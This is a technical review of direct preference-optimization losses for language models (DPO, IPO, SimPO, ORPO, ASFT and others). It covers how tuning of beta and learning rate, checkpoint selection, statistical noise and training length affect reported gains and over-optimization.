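*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) uses the term "same-item optimism" for the inflation that comes from choosing and scoring checkpoints on the same problems. In the paper's main set of 75 supervised runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points. But in 60 runs on mathematics, with MATH-500 among the tests, choosing checkpoints by accuracy on about 300 validation problems and scoring them on separate test problems gained 0.01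 points over keeping the last checkpoint, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

Some checkpoint selection was necessary for the run that collapsed, because its last checkpoint would have been a poor choice. A possible compromise is to average the scores of neighbouring checkpoints, which raised the accuracy of decisions between models by 2.4 percent across 30 tasks in *Signal and Noise* (2025). An average over a stable stretch of the curve would have been a steadier basis for comparing betas than a single peak.

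### Why a low beta can end in collapse

The run that collapsed had a learning rate of 1e-6, which isn't high in itself. The original DPO paper used the same value, though with betas of 0.1 and 0.5. A learning rate that is safe at one beta can therefore be too high at another.

This is partly because pairs keep contributing to the gradient for longer at a low beta. At beta 0.001, a pair with a margin of 100 nats still has 95 percent of its initial weight in the gradient, so training continues to push apart solutions that the model already separates by a wide margin.

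This is more harmful because DPO often makes the correct solutions less likely in the process. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows how severe the drop can be in a very simple case. It trained three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, on a single prompt with one-token answers such as "Yes" and "No". The probability of the preferred token fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all answers to the one that was already most likely, which need not be the chosen one. Longer training doesn't usually reverse the drop in the chosen answers' probability. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 percent of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch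 kept losing it in each of the next three.

A model can keep improving while this happens, which would explain a peak followed by a collapse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes such a sequence in an online reinforcement learning method, where the model generates its own answers during training. At first the likelihood of correct answers stagnated while the reward rose. From about step 60 the likelihood declined slowly, and the reward still rose. After about step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. DPO is a different method, and its collapse in the MATH-500 runs may have had another cause, but a drop in the log-probabilities of the correct solutions would still be worth watching for, because it appears well before the score falls.

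### A loss without the pull towards the reference

Xu and colleagues responded to the trade-off by removing the pull towards the reference model and weakening the push against incorrect solutions. Write L for the log-likelihood of a solution under the model in training. Their loss is

loss = −L(chosen) + α × L(rejected)

When α is 1, the two solutions count equally, and the loss is essentially the linear loss that DPO approaches as beta goes to zero. The paper's preferred version sets α to 0.8, and neither version has a beta parameter.

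Splitting the weighted loss into two parts shows what α does:

loss = 0.8 × [L(rejected) − L(chosen)] + 0.2 × [−L(chosen)]

The first part is the symmetric loss, scaled down. The second is ordinary supervised training on the correct solution. Suppose an update lowers L by 6 for the correct solution and by 7 for the incorrect one. The symmetric loss changes by 6 − 7 = −1, so the update improves it. The weighted loss changes by 6 − 0.8 × 7 = +0.4, so the update makes it worse. In general, an update that lowers L for both solutions improves the weighted loss only if the fall for the correct solution is less than 80 percent of the fall for the incorrect one. L can still collapse for both solutions if it falls fast enough for the incorrect one, but the weighted loss no longer rewards the worst cases, where it falls nearly as much for the correct one.

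The DPO gradient weights the two solutions in a pair equally at every beta, so tuning beta and the learning rate cannot reproduce the effect of setting α to 0.8.

### How much of the gain comes from the objective

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the best DPO configuration scored 47.2 percent, the symmetric loss 47.7 and the weighted loss 48.3. The weighted loss therefore gained 1.1 points over DPO. Xu and colleagues had already tuned DPO's learning rate at two betas, so the gain does not come simply from comparing against an untuned baseline.

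The 0.5-point gain from DPO to the symmetric loss is weak evidence for a new objective, because it could still come from tuning. The best DPO result used a beta of 0.001, the lowest value in the grid, and the symmetric loss corresponds to the limit as beta approaches zero. DPO with a beta of 0.0001 and a suitable learning rate should therefore come close to 47.7, provided both losses treat solution length in the same way.

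The other 0.6 points come from the weight of 0.8, which is a real change of objective, but a gain this small is hard to distinguish from noise. AIME24 has only 30 problems, yet it counts for a fifth of the five-benchmark average. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the AIME24 score of another model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 percent across sixteen random seeds. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives a spread of ±4.8 points for that model on AIME24. If that spread is treated as a standard deviation, it adds about 1 point of noise to the average when each problem is answered once. With sixteen answers per problem, the noise falls to 0.24 points, or 0.34 points for the difference between two models.

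By that estimate, which ignores noise from the other four benchmarks, the 0.6-point gain from the weighting is less than twice its standard error, while the full 1.1-point gain is about three times its standard error. The weighted loss is probably better than the DPO runs it was compared with, but the results don't show how much of the advantage would remain after a DPO sweep at lower betas. The weight of 0.8 also has to be chosen, and trying more values increases the chance that one does well by luck.

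On balance, tuning explains at least as much as the objective does. Changing only the learning rate moved DPO's peak on MATH-500 by up to 1.4 points, although that figure includes some selection bias. The case for the objective rests mainly on the extra weight for correct solutions, which has a plausible mechanism and a small measured gain.

The starting model matters too. When Xu and colleagues applied the weighted loss to a stronger supervised model, it scored 83.1 percent on MATH-500, compared with 81.3 for the best DPO configuration. Both the starting model and the loss changed, so the 1.8-point gain can't all be credited to the loss. They consider the new model on par with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on 800,000 examples, against 131,000 here. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 84.9 percent for the DeepSeek model on the same benchmark,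 so that comparison holds only within one evaluation set-up. Because the new model has the same 1.5 billion parameters as the earlier ones, its score helps to rule out model capacity as the reason the DPO runs stopped at 78, 80 or 81 percent.

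## Alignment methods compared after each is tuned

A new preference loss may beat DPO only because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to rule this out by tuning eight direct alignment methods over similar hyperparameter grids. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, but one group of losses stayed ahead in the larger models.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarize Reddit posts, and they trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the general instructions in UltraFeedback. Each run started from a supervised model and made one pass over the preference pairs in batches of 128. The planned learning rates were 3e-7, 5e-7, 7e-7 and 1e-6, with at least six betas at each. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

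### Pairwise and pointwise losses

All eight methods give each answer a score, then put the scores of the chosen and rejected answers into a loss. DPO, IPO, NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO use log π − log π_ref as the score. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The last three methods need no reference model.

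DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference Δ between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. DPO and ORPO apply −log σ to βΔ. SimPO applies it to βΔ − γ, where γ is a constant, so the chosen answer has to outscore the rejected one by a set amount. IPO penalizes the squared distance between Δ and a target of 1/(2β).

ASFT, NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO are pointwise losses, which have a separate term for each answer. With a beta added, ASFT's loss is

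loss = −log σ(β × score of chosen) − log σ(−β × score of rejected)

This pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, however far apart they already are. (Cal-DPO contains a pairwise term as well, but it also sets a target for each score separately.)

Suppose beta is 1, the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected answer scores 1. The DPO loss is then 0.13 and the ASFT loss is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, the DPO loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between them, but the ASFT loss drops to 0.63. A pointwise loss can therefore fall when both scores move together, even if the ranking does not improve.

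### The cost of a missing beta

ASFT and ORPO have no tunable beta and in effect run at a beta of 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best learning rate for each method at that value, then tuned beta as well. Tuning beta raised the win rate on summarization by 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO. For the 8B model, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.27 and 3.46 points, respectively.

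Tuned ASFT won 87.2 percent of the summary comparisons. Tuning beta added about 43 points, so ASFT must have won about 44 percent with beta at 1, compared with 35.6 percent for the supervised model it started from. Anyone who had tuned only the learning rate would have concluded that ASFT barely works, when the value of beta was limiting it. Picking the best of many runs inflates a score a little, but not enough to explain a 43-point gain.

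The gradient suggests why ASFT suffered so much. At beta 1, σ of the log-odds is simply p, so the loss becomes

loss = −log p(chosen) − log(1 − p(rejected))

The first term is ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer. At beta 1, the gradient with respect to log p has size 1 for the chosen answer and p/(1 − p) for the rejected answer, which falls from 0.43 to 0.11 as p drops from 0.3 to 0.1. ASFT therefore largely repeats the model's earlier supervised training. When beta is close to zero, σ is about 0.5 for every answer and the two gradients are nearly equal in size. ASFT's best beta for summarization was 0.001. ORPO is pairwise, so it balances the two gradients at every beta as long as the two answers have similar probabilities, which may be why it lost less.

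ORPO and ASFT both originally included an extra supervised term so that supervised training and alignment could happen in one stage. In a separate test on the 8B model with UltraFeedback alone, one-stage ORPO scored 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Supervised training followed by ORPO without the extra term scored 24.1 percent, close to DPO's 23.4. When Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the extra term in the second stage, ORPO scored only 13.4 percent, so starting from a supervised model wasn't enough. ASFT gained less from the separation, rising from 14.5 to 16.4 percent. These improvements came from changing the objective, so a learning-rate sweep would not have found them.

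### Scores after tuning

The table gives each method's best result in three of the setups. The summarization column shows the share of 500 prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary, and the UltraFeedback columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last two columns count the runs in the published grid for the 8B model.

| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | UltraFeedback, 3B | UltraFeedback, 8B | Runs, 8B | Best rate, 8B |
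|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | – | – |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 18 | 1e-6 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 18 | 1e-6 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 7 | 6e-7 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 24 | 5e-7 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28 | 3e-7 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 36 | 3e-7 |
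| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 24 | 3e-7 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 24 | 7e-7 |

On summarization, every method except ASFT won more than 90 percent of comparisons. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the top seven methods are too close to rank. The evaluation may also understate differences between methods, because once a model wins nine in ten comparisons against the same reference summaries, a better model has little room to score higher.

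The 3B model trained on UltraFeedback finished between 10.3 and 11.4 percent with all eight losses. The 8B model finished above 20 percent with the same losses and pairs, so neither the objective nor the data alone explains the 3B model's low scores. The smaller model was probably limited by its capacity or by what it learned before preference training.

At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method, with the worst pairwise result at 26.8 and the best pointwise result at 23.2. The same was true for Mistral 7B on both AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, a set of 500 harder technical prompts. The type of score seems to matter much less, since ORPO with log-odds and IPO with DPO's score did equally well at 8B.

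A similar gap appeared on mathematics benchmarks, which are scored without a judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. The pairwise and pointwise methods had overlapping scores with the 7B model, but with the 14B model the pairwise methods scored 31.5 to 32.8 percent and the pointwise methods 30.8 to 31.0 percent.

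A cleaner comparison uses the same score, from a method called AlphaPO, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so that only the type of loss changes. The pairwise version led by 0.2 points at 7B and 2.4 at 14B. But AlphaPO has an extra setting, α, and at 14B the pointwise version did best at the lowest α tested, so some of the 2.4-point lead may come from tuning.

### What the permutation test adds

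Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the gap between the groups could be a coincidence. It works like this:

1. Take the eight final scores and subtract the average of the four pointwise methods from the average of the four pairwise ones. For AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, the difference is 5.13 points.
2. Repeat the calculation for every way of splitting eight methods into two groups of four. There are 70 ways.
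3. Count the splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one, and divide by 70.

The four pairwise methods hold the top four places, so only the actual split gives a gap of 5.13. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. It would be the same if the pairwise methods had led by a tenth of a point, so it supports the ordering of the groups but does not measure the size of the gap.

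At 8B, all four evaluation measures gave a p-value of 0.014, but they score the same eight models, so they aren't independent confirmations. At 3B, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and ArenaHard also gave 0.014, with gaps of 1.51 and 1.40 points. The length-controlled win rate gave 0.057, and MT-Bench, in which a judge grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, gave 0.443. The pairwise advantage therefore looks smaller at 3B, but it may still exist.

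The test also treats each method's score as exact, although each cell of the grid was run only once. But at 8B, the lowest pairwise average over a method's top three settings was 25.7 and the highest pointwise average was 22.8, so the gap doesn't depend on one lucky run per method.

### The capacity explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two kinds of loss treat a model's tendency to score both answers high on some prompts and low on others. A pairwise loss is unaffected by this bias, but a pointwise loss pushes the model to remove it by moving both scores together. They suggest that this takes up capacity the model could have used to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly.

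If this explanation is right, the gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for both jobs, and on a very hard one it has too little even to remove the bias. The paper treats summarization as easy, the 3B model on UltraFeedback as hard, and the 7B and 8B models as intermediate.

A simulation reproduced the pattern in tiny neural networks trained to rank pairs of numbers. One version added a constant to both numbers on half of the prompts. Without the constant, all the losses reached the same accuracy. With the constant, the pointwise losses did about as well as the pairwise ones in a network with one hidden unit, worse with three units, and equally well with more than four. The results are averaged over 1,000 seeds, so noise isn't a concern. In the real 8B models, scores varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training than after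 pointwise training, as the explanation predicts. The 3B results were mixed.

These results show that pointwise losses remove prompt bias, but they are weaker evidence that removing it uses up capacity in a language model. The simulation kept beta at 1 for every loss, although tuning beta raised ASFT's score by 8 points in the 8B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues had no separate measure of difficulty and matched the real models to the network sizes by comparing their results. The evidence for easy tasks comes only from summarization, where the judge may have made the differences look smaller. It would be more convincing to show the gap opening and then closing on one task as the model grows.

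Training time, rather than model capacity, could be the limit. One pass over 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 128 is only about 478 updates. If pointwise losses use some of those updates to shift scores, they would fall behind in a short run even if the model had spare capacity. Training for two or three epochs would help distinguish these explanations, because it should ease a shortage of updates but not a shortage of capacity.

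### Best settings at the edge of the grid

Tuning may also account for part of the gap. In the Llama and Mistral set-ups, the best betas all lie inside the ranges that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, partly because they extended several ranges downwards for summarization. But the best learning rate was the highest or lowest in the sweep in 22 of the 31 combinations of method and set-up, and the lowest in 17 of those, so better rates may lie outside the sweep. These counts leave out SimPO at 8B, which had only one learning rate.

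At 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tested, 1e-6, while APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest, 3e-7. All five might therefore improve on a wider grid. If the three pointwise methods gained more than DPO and IPO, the gap between the two groups would shrink. Testing the pointwise methods at 1e-7 would take little compute.

The learning rate probably matters apart from its ratio to beta, so the edges of the grid may not be harmless. If only the ratio mattered, lowering the rate would have the same effect as raising beta, and the grid already covers higher betas. The best rate should then fall anywhere in the range, but APO-Zero did best at 3e-7 in all four set-ups. The evidence for the ratio is that each method followed a similar curve at 3B and 8B when Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against it.

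The search was also less even than the design suggests. For DPO and IPO on the Llama models, Gorbatovski and colleagues dropped the learning rate of 3e-7 because performance had kept getting worse from 1e-6 down to 5e-7. That is reasonable at 8B but less convincing at 3B, where DPO on summarization and IPO on UltraFeedback both did best at 7e-7. On Mistral, both methods did best at 3e-7. A trend on one model is a weak guide to another, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings don't carry over between datasets.

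Still, the omission can't have created the pairwise advantage, because leaving out a setting can only lower a method's best score. The number of runs can't have created it either, because the best of NCA's 36 runs benefited more from chance than the best of SimPO's 7, and SimPO still scored more than four points higher.

### SimPO's lead over tuned baselines

Uneven tuning ranges had a larger effect in an earlier comparison. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reported that their new method beat the best competitor by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 in four set-ups. They took tuning seriously by the standards of the time, warning that earlier papers might have used poorly tuned baselines and searching four learning rates for every method.

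For DPO, the 2024 search also covered betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which makes 12 combinations with the learning rates. For SimPO, it listed two betas and six values of γ, which makes 48. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that the best DPO betas on UltraFeedback were 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B, both below the lowest value in the 2024 search. For IPO, the 2024 search went no lower than a beta of 0.01, which gives a target margin of 50 nats. The later optimum on UltraFeedback was 0.001, which gives a margin of 500 nats.

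Both studies did supervised training on a dataset called UltraChat, then preference training on UltraFeedback, and both report length-controlled win rates:

| Method | Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 27.7 |

The base models differ, so only comparisons within a column are fair. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points in the 2024 study and by 0.8 in the later one. IPO went from 3.8 points behind DPO to 1.4 ahead. ORPO went from last of the four methods to nearly tied for first. Meng and colleagues ran ORPO in its original form, with the supervised term and no beta.

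Much of SimPO's lead in 2024 therefore probably came from the hyperparameter ranges searched. The later study didn't fully tune SimPO either. It used one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to beta at 8B, so it may have missed a real advantage of SimPO.

### How much of the grid works well

Ease of tuning can also be a reason to choose a method. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO), which divides by answer length, across whole hyperparameter grids. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from another, with a reward model as the judge. The grids covered learning rates from 1e-6 to 2e-5 and one or three epochs, and the project used about 86,000 GPU-hours.

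DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings. SimPO's answers beat DPO's on 51.1 percent of prompts and lost on 47.5 percent. The gap widened when Ahrabian and colleagues compared each method's 75th-percentile run, which did better than three quarters of the runs in its grid. In that comparison, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3 percent of prompts. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the supervised model. A developer who can train only a few models might therefore do better with SimPO or LN-DPO, even if the best DPO model is about as good.

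However, this kind of robustness depends on the grid as well as the method. The DPO betas ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a fiftyfold range, while the SimPO betas ran from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range will usually include more bad settings. Ahrabian and colleagues extended each range until the results levelled off or became very erratic, which is sensible but doesn't ensure that each range includes a similar share of bad settings. They also found that lower betas gave DPO higher but more variable scores, so dropping 0.3 and 0.5 from the grid might have made DPO look considerably more robust.

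### Twenty losses without tuning

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 alternatives without tuning any of them. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with each method on five seeds, 100 runs in all, at a learning rate of 1e-6, and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Plain DPO averaged 49.8 percent, and no alternative was significantly better. Li concludes that developers can safely use DPO and that changing the loss makes a difference of about one point.

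With 19 comparisons, one or so would look significant by luck at the usual 5 percent threshold. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. This protects against false discoveries but makes real differences harder to find. The smallest detectable difference follows from the spread between seeds:

1. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If an alternative varies as much, the standard error of the difference between two five-seed averages is 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points.
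2. With so few seeds, a difference has to be about 4.3 standard errors to pass the 0.0026 threshold.
3. An alternative therefore has to beat DPO by about 6 points to count as significant. For an 80 percent chance of passing, its true advantage has to be nearly 8 points.

Li states that the design has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but that is far too optimistic given this spread. Two alternatives, ORPO (53.9 percent) and DPOP (53.6 percent), which reweights the loss, scored about 4 points above DPO. Both differences would have been statistically significant without the correction. The experiment is too small to show whether those gains are real, so it can't support the conclusion that the loss hardly matters.

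The spread across seeds is uncertain. Li found that a software bug had given every seed the same order of training data, and that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs. Their accuracies still varied, and it isn't clear why. When Li fixed the bug and retrained DPO with three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.61. If that figure is right and another method varies equally little across seeds, a difference of about 1.7 points would be enough to distinguish it from DPO.

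Li argues that tuning each method would probably not have changed the outcome, but ASFT's gain of 43 points from tuning beta is a reason for more caution. The only significant result in Li's comparison, SimPO's score of 38.2 percent, may come from a poor setting. Li describes the settings as published defaults, but lists SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5. At Li's values, SimPO reaches its target only when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by 5 nats, which makes each token about 150 times as likely on average. With a beta of 2 and a γ of 1, which Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3, half a nat is enough. At Li's setting the pairs never come close to the target, so they keep driving updates at almost full strength throughout training.

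The same setting did not hurt the 7B model, which Li trained with LoRA. SimPO scored 85.8 percent, the best of the five methods Li tried at that size, against 83.9 for DPO. Li attributes the reversal to model size. But Li tried only one setting per method, so the reversal could equally have occurred because this beta suits the 7B runs and not the 1.5B ones. A SimPO sweep at 1.5B with betas around 2 would show how much of the 11.5-point deficit remains after tuning.

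## Training length and beta at three model sizes

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained every model for one pass over the preference pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether a shorter or longer run would have done better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tracked win rates during a single epoch while varying beta, the loss and model size. In many of their runs, the win rate peaked well before the epoch ended and then fell.

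Researchers call this decline over-optimization, and they knew it from reinforcement learning, where the reward model is trained on the supervised model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the language model's answers drift away from those used to train the reward model, and the reward model becomes inaccurate. The reward model's scores keep rising while human judges see no improvement, or even a decline. DPO has no separate reward model, so it wasn't obvious that it would have the same problem.

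### Win rates within one epoch

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. At each size they trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − βΔ), using seven betas for each method, for a total of 63 runs. One epoch was about 719 updates at a batch size of 128. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries at four points during each run and at its end.

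All the runs used the RMSProp optimizer with a learning rate of 5e-7. Like AdamW, RMSProp largely removes beta's direct effect on the step size. Lower betas led to a larger final KL, as expected from the usual description of beta.

For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the model's KL from the reference increased. The low-beta runs followed the same pattern during training, scoring highest after a quarter of the data and then declining as their KL kept growing. A quarter of the data is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

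A low beta takes the model past the peak sooner, so beta and training length partly substitute for each other. A developer who scores only the final checkpoints might reject a low beta that would have worked well in a shorter run. Training past the peak could also explain why, of Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback runs with equal losses, the one with the higher KL had the lower win rate.

Each setting had only one run, and with 256 prompts the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 3 points, so the exact position of any single peak is uncertain. The hump is much better supported because it recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on a different dataset, about helpfulness and harmlessness.

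### A formula for the hump

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

R is the quality of the answers, measured by win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, where R = bd.

Suppose that R is the gain in win rate over the supervised model, in percentage points, and that a is 20 and b is 10 (both invented values). R then peaks at log d = 1, where d is 2.72 and the KL is 7.4 nats.

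| KL in nats | d | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 26.1 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 27.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 24.5 |
| 36 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. In this example, any KL between 4 and 16 nats gives a result less than 3 points below the peak, a difference that would be hard to detect with a test on 256 prompts. At higher KL the loss grows, and the formula predicts that the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak, whatever the constants are.

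The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in √KL fit about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls with √KL, but they don't show that the formula's logarithm is right.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against how far the log-probability of the chosen answers had fallen. Win rates again rose and then declined, so a moderate drop went along with better summaries and only a larger drop with worse ones. A drop during a DPO run is therefore an ambiguous warning sign.

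### The missing minimum

Most datasets have one fixed label per pair, and the DPO loss treats that label as certain, so the loss for a single pair keeps falling as the margin Δ grows. If the model can fit every pair, no finite margin minimizes the loss at any beta. The loss for a pair would have a minimum at a finite margin if the dataset included conflicting labels from different judges.

Beta then affects only how quickly the push fades during training, not where the model ends up. The stopping point and the learning rate determine how far the model moves, so training length acts as a hidden regularizer, limiting how closely the model fits its data.

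We can see how the margin grows in a simple case, where we train on one pair using plain SGD with learning rate η. We assume that the squared norm of the gradient of Δ with respect to the weights is a constant c.

1. Each step raises Δ by about ηcβσ(−βΔ).
2. Write u for βΔ. Each step then raises u by ηcβ² / (1 + e^u).
3. Treating the steps as continuous and integrating from u = 0 gives u + e^u − 1 = ηcβ²s after s steps.
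4. Once u is large, e^u dominates the left side, so Δ ≈ (1/β) log(ηcβ²s).

The margin never stops growing, but it grows more and more slowly. Doubling the steps adds 0.69/β nats, or about 7 at β = 0.1 and 69 at β = 0.01. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect, because only the product of learning rate and steps matters. With RMSProp or AdamW the margin can grow faster, because these optimizers scale shrinking gradients back up.

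Azar and colleagues criticized DPO on these grounds in 2023, when they proposed IPO. Rafailov and colleagues summarize their argument as saying that DPO's loss doesn't effectively enforce the KL constraint. IPO replaces it with a squared loss, which Rafailov and colleagues write as (βΔ − 1)². This loss is lowest when the margin Δ is 1/β, or 10 nats at a beta of 0.1, and the gradient pulls larger margins back toward that target. (The target is twice that of the version Gorbatovski and colleagues used.) Longer training brings the margins closer to the target instead of increasing them indefinitely.

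The results partly support this remedy. IPO ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same beta and over-optimized less. The 6.9B IPO model hardly declined, though the smaller ones still did. The lower KL alone is weak evidence, because beta sets a finite target in IPO's loss but not in DPO's. Better control also doesn't necessarily produce a better model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on Llama models, the best DPO and IPO scores differed by at most 1.4 points. IPO's main benefit may be that its results depend less on when training stops.

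SLiC complicates the explanation because it declined much as DPO did, even though its loss reaches its minimum of zero at a finite margin, 1/β. The difference from IPO may be that SLiC doesn't reduce a margin that has passed 1/β, so updates on other pairs can keep increasing it.

The missing minimum also doesn't explain why the summaries got worse so soon. After a quarter of an epoch, the model has not trained on any pair twice and its margins are still finite. Rafailov and colleagues point to another gap in the loss, which constrains only the answers in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, and no judge has seen C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. A model that writes A and B half the time each therefore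 has the same loss as one that almost always writes C and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B.

They found a similar effect in a small recurrent network trained on a single preference between two sequences. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network came to assign substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, and the trend was similar at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. IPO limits how far apart the two answers in a pair can move, but it doesn't control which other answers gain probability.

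### Choosing a checkpoint

If the best model appears partway through a run, developers usually try to find it by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. This worked poorly for Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained models on UltraFeedback with LoRA, a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-5, then measured win rates against the starting model after every epoch.

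DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply in every base model tested. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses often went with better win rates. Rafailov and colleagues had also found little relationship between loss and win rate.

The shape of the loss is one possible explanation. Suppose a model ranks 70 percent of validation pairs correctly, with βΔ at 1 for those pairs and −1 for the rest. The average loss is 0.61. If more training doubles every margin, the ranking stays the same, but the average loss rises to 0.73 because the loss on the wrongly ranked pairs increases more than the loss on the others falls. The model's answers may get better or worse while this happens.

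Barla and colleagues argue that developers can't use early stopping because they can't monitor the quality of generated answers during training. But developers could test saved checkpoints, since the paper's evaluation of an 8B model took only about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours to train for an epoch. They could choose the checkpoint by win rate on one set of prompts and report its score on another, which would avoid the selection bias that inflated the MATH-500 peaks.

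Their own remedy, PEPO, trains several copies of the added LoRA matrices on separate parts of the data. To generate an answer, PEPO gives each possible next token the lowest probability any copy assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An answer that only one copy favours therefore becomes unlikely. With three copies for Llama and two for the 7B models, win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling.

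Part of that stability may come from shorter training. Each of the three copies sees a third of the pairs, so with about 61,000 pairs in batches of 64, each gets roughly 320 updates per epoch, compared with 955 in ordinary DPO. Plotting both methods against the number of updates would show how much of the difference remains. The DPO runs also used one seed and one combination of beta and learning rate, and another combination might have delayed or reduced the decline.

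### More than one epoch

A second epoch did not clearly help in a more conventional set-up. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with plain DPO and three variants that add a margin or weight by one, at a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6. All four models ranked held-out pairs less accurately after two epochs than after one, by 2.0 to 2.8 points, which is far more than the variation between seeds. Scores on RewardBench, another test of whether a model can rank answers, also fell by about 2 points.

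The effect on the answers themselves is less clear. Chittepu and colleagues used a reward model to compare each variant's answers with those of plain DPO. A second epoch raised the win rate from 54.9 to 57.6 percent for one variant and from 53.7 to 59.5 percent for another, but lowered it from 61.3 to 56.1 percent for the third. They give no win rate for plain DPO after two epochs, which suggests that they compared the two-epoch variants with a two-epoch DPO model. If so, a higher win rate may only mean that plain DPO got worse faster than the variant did.

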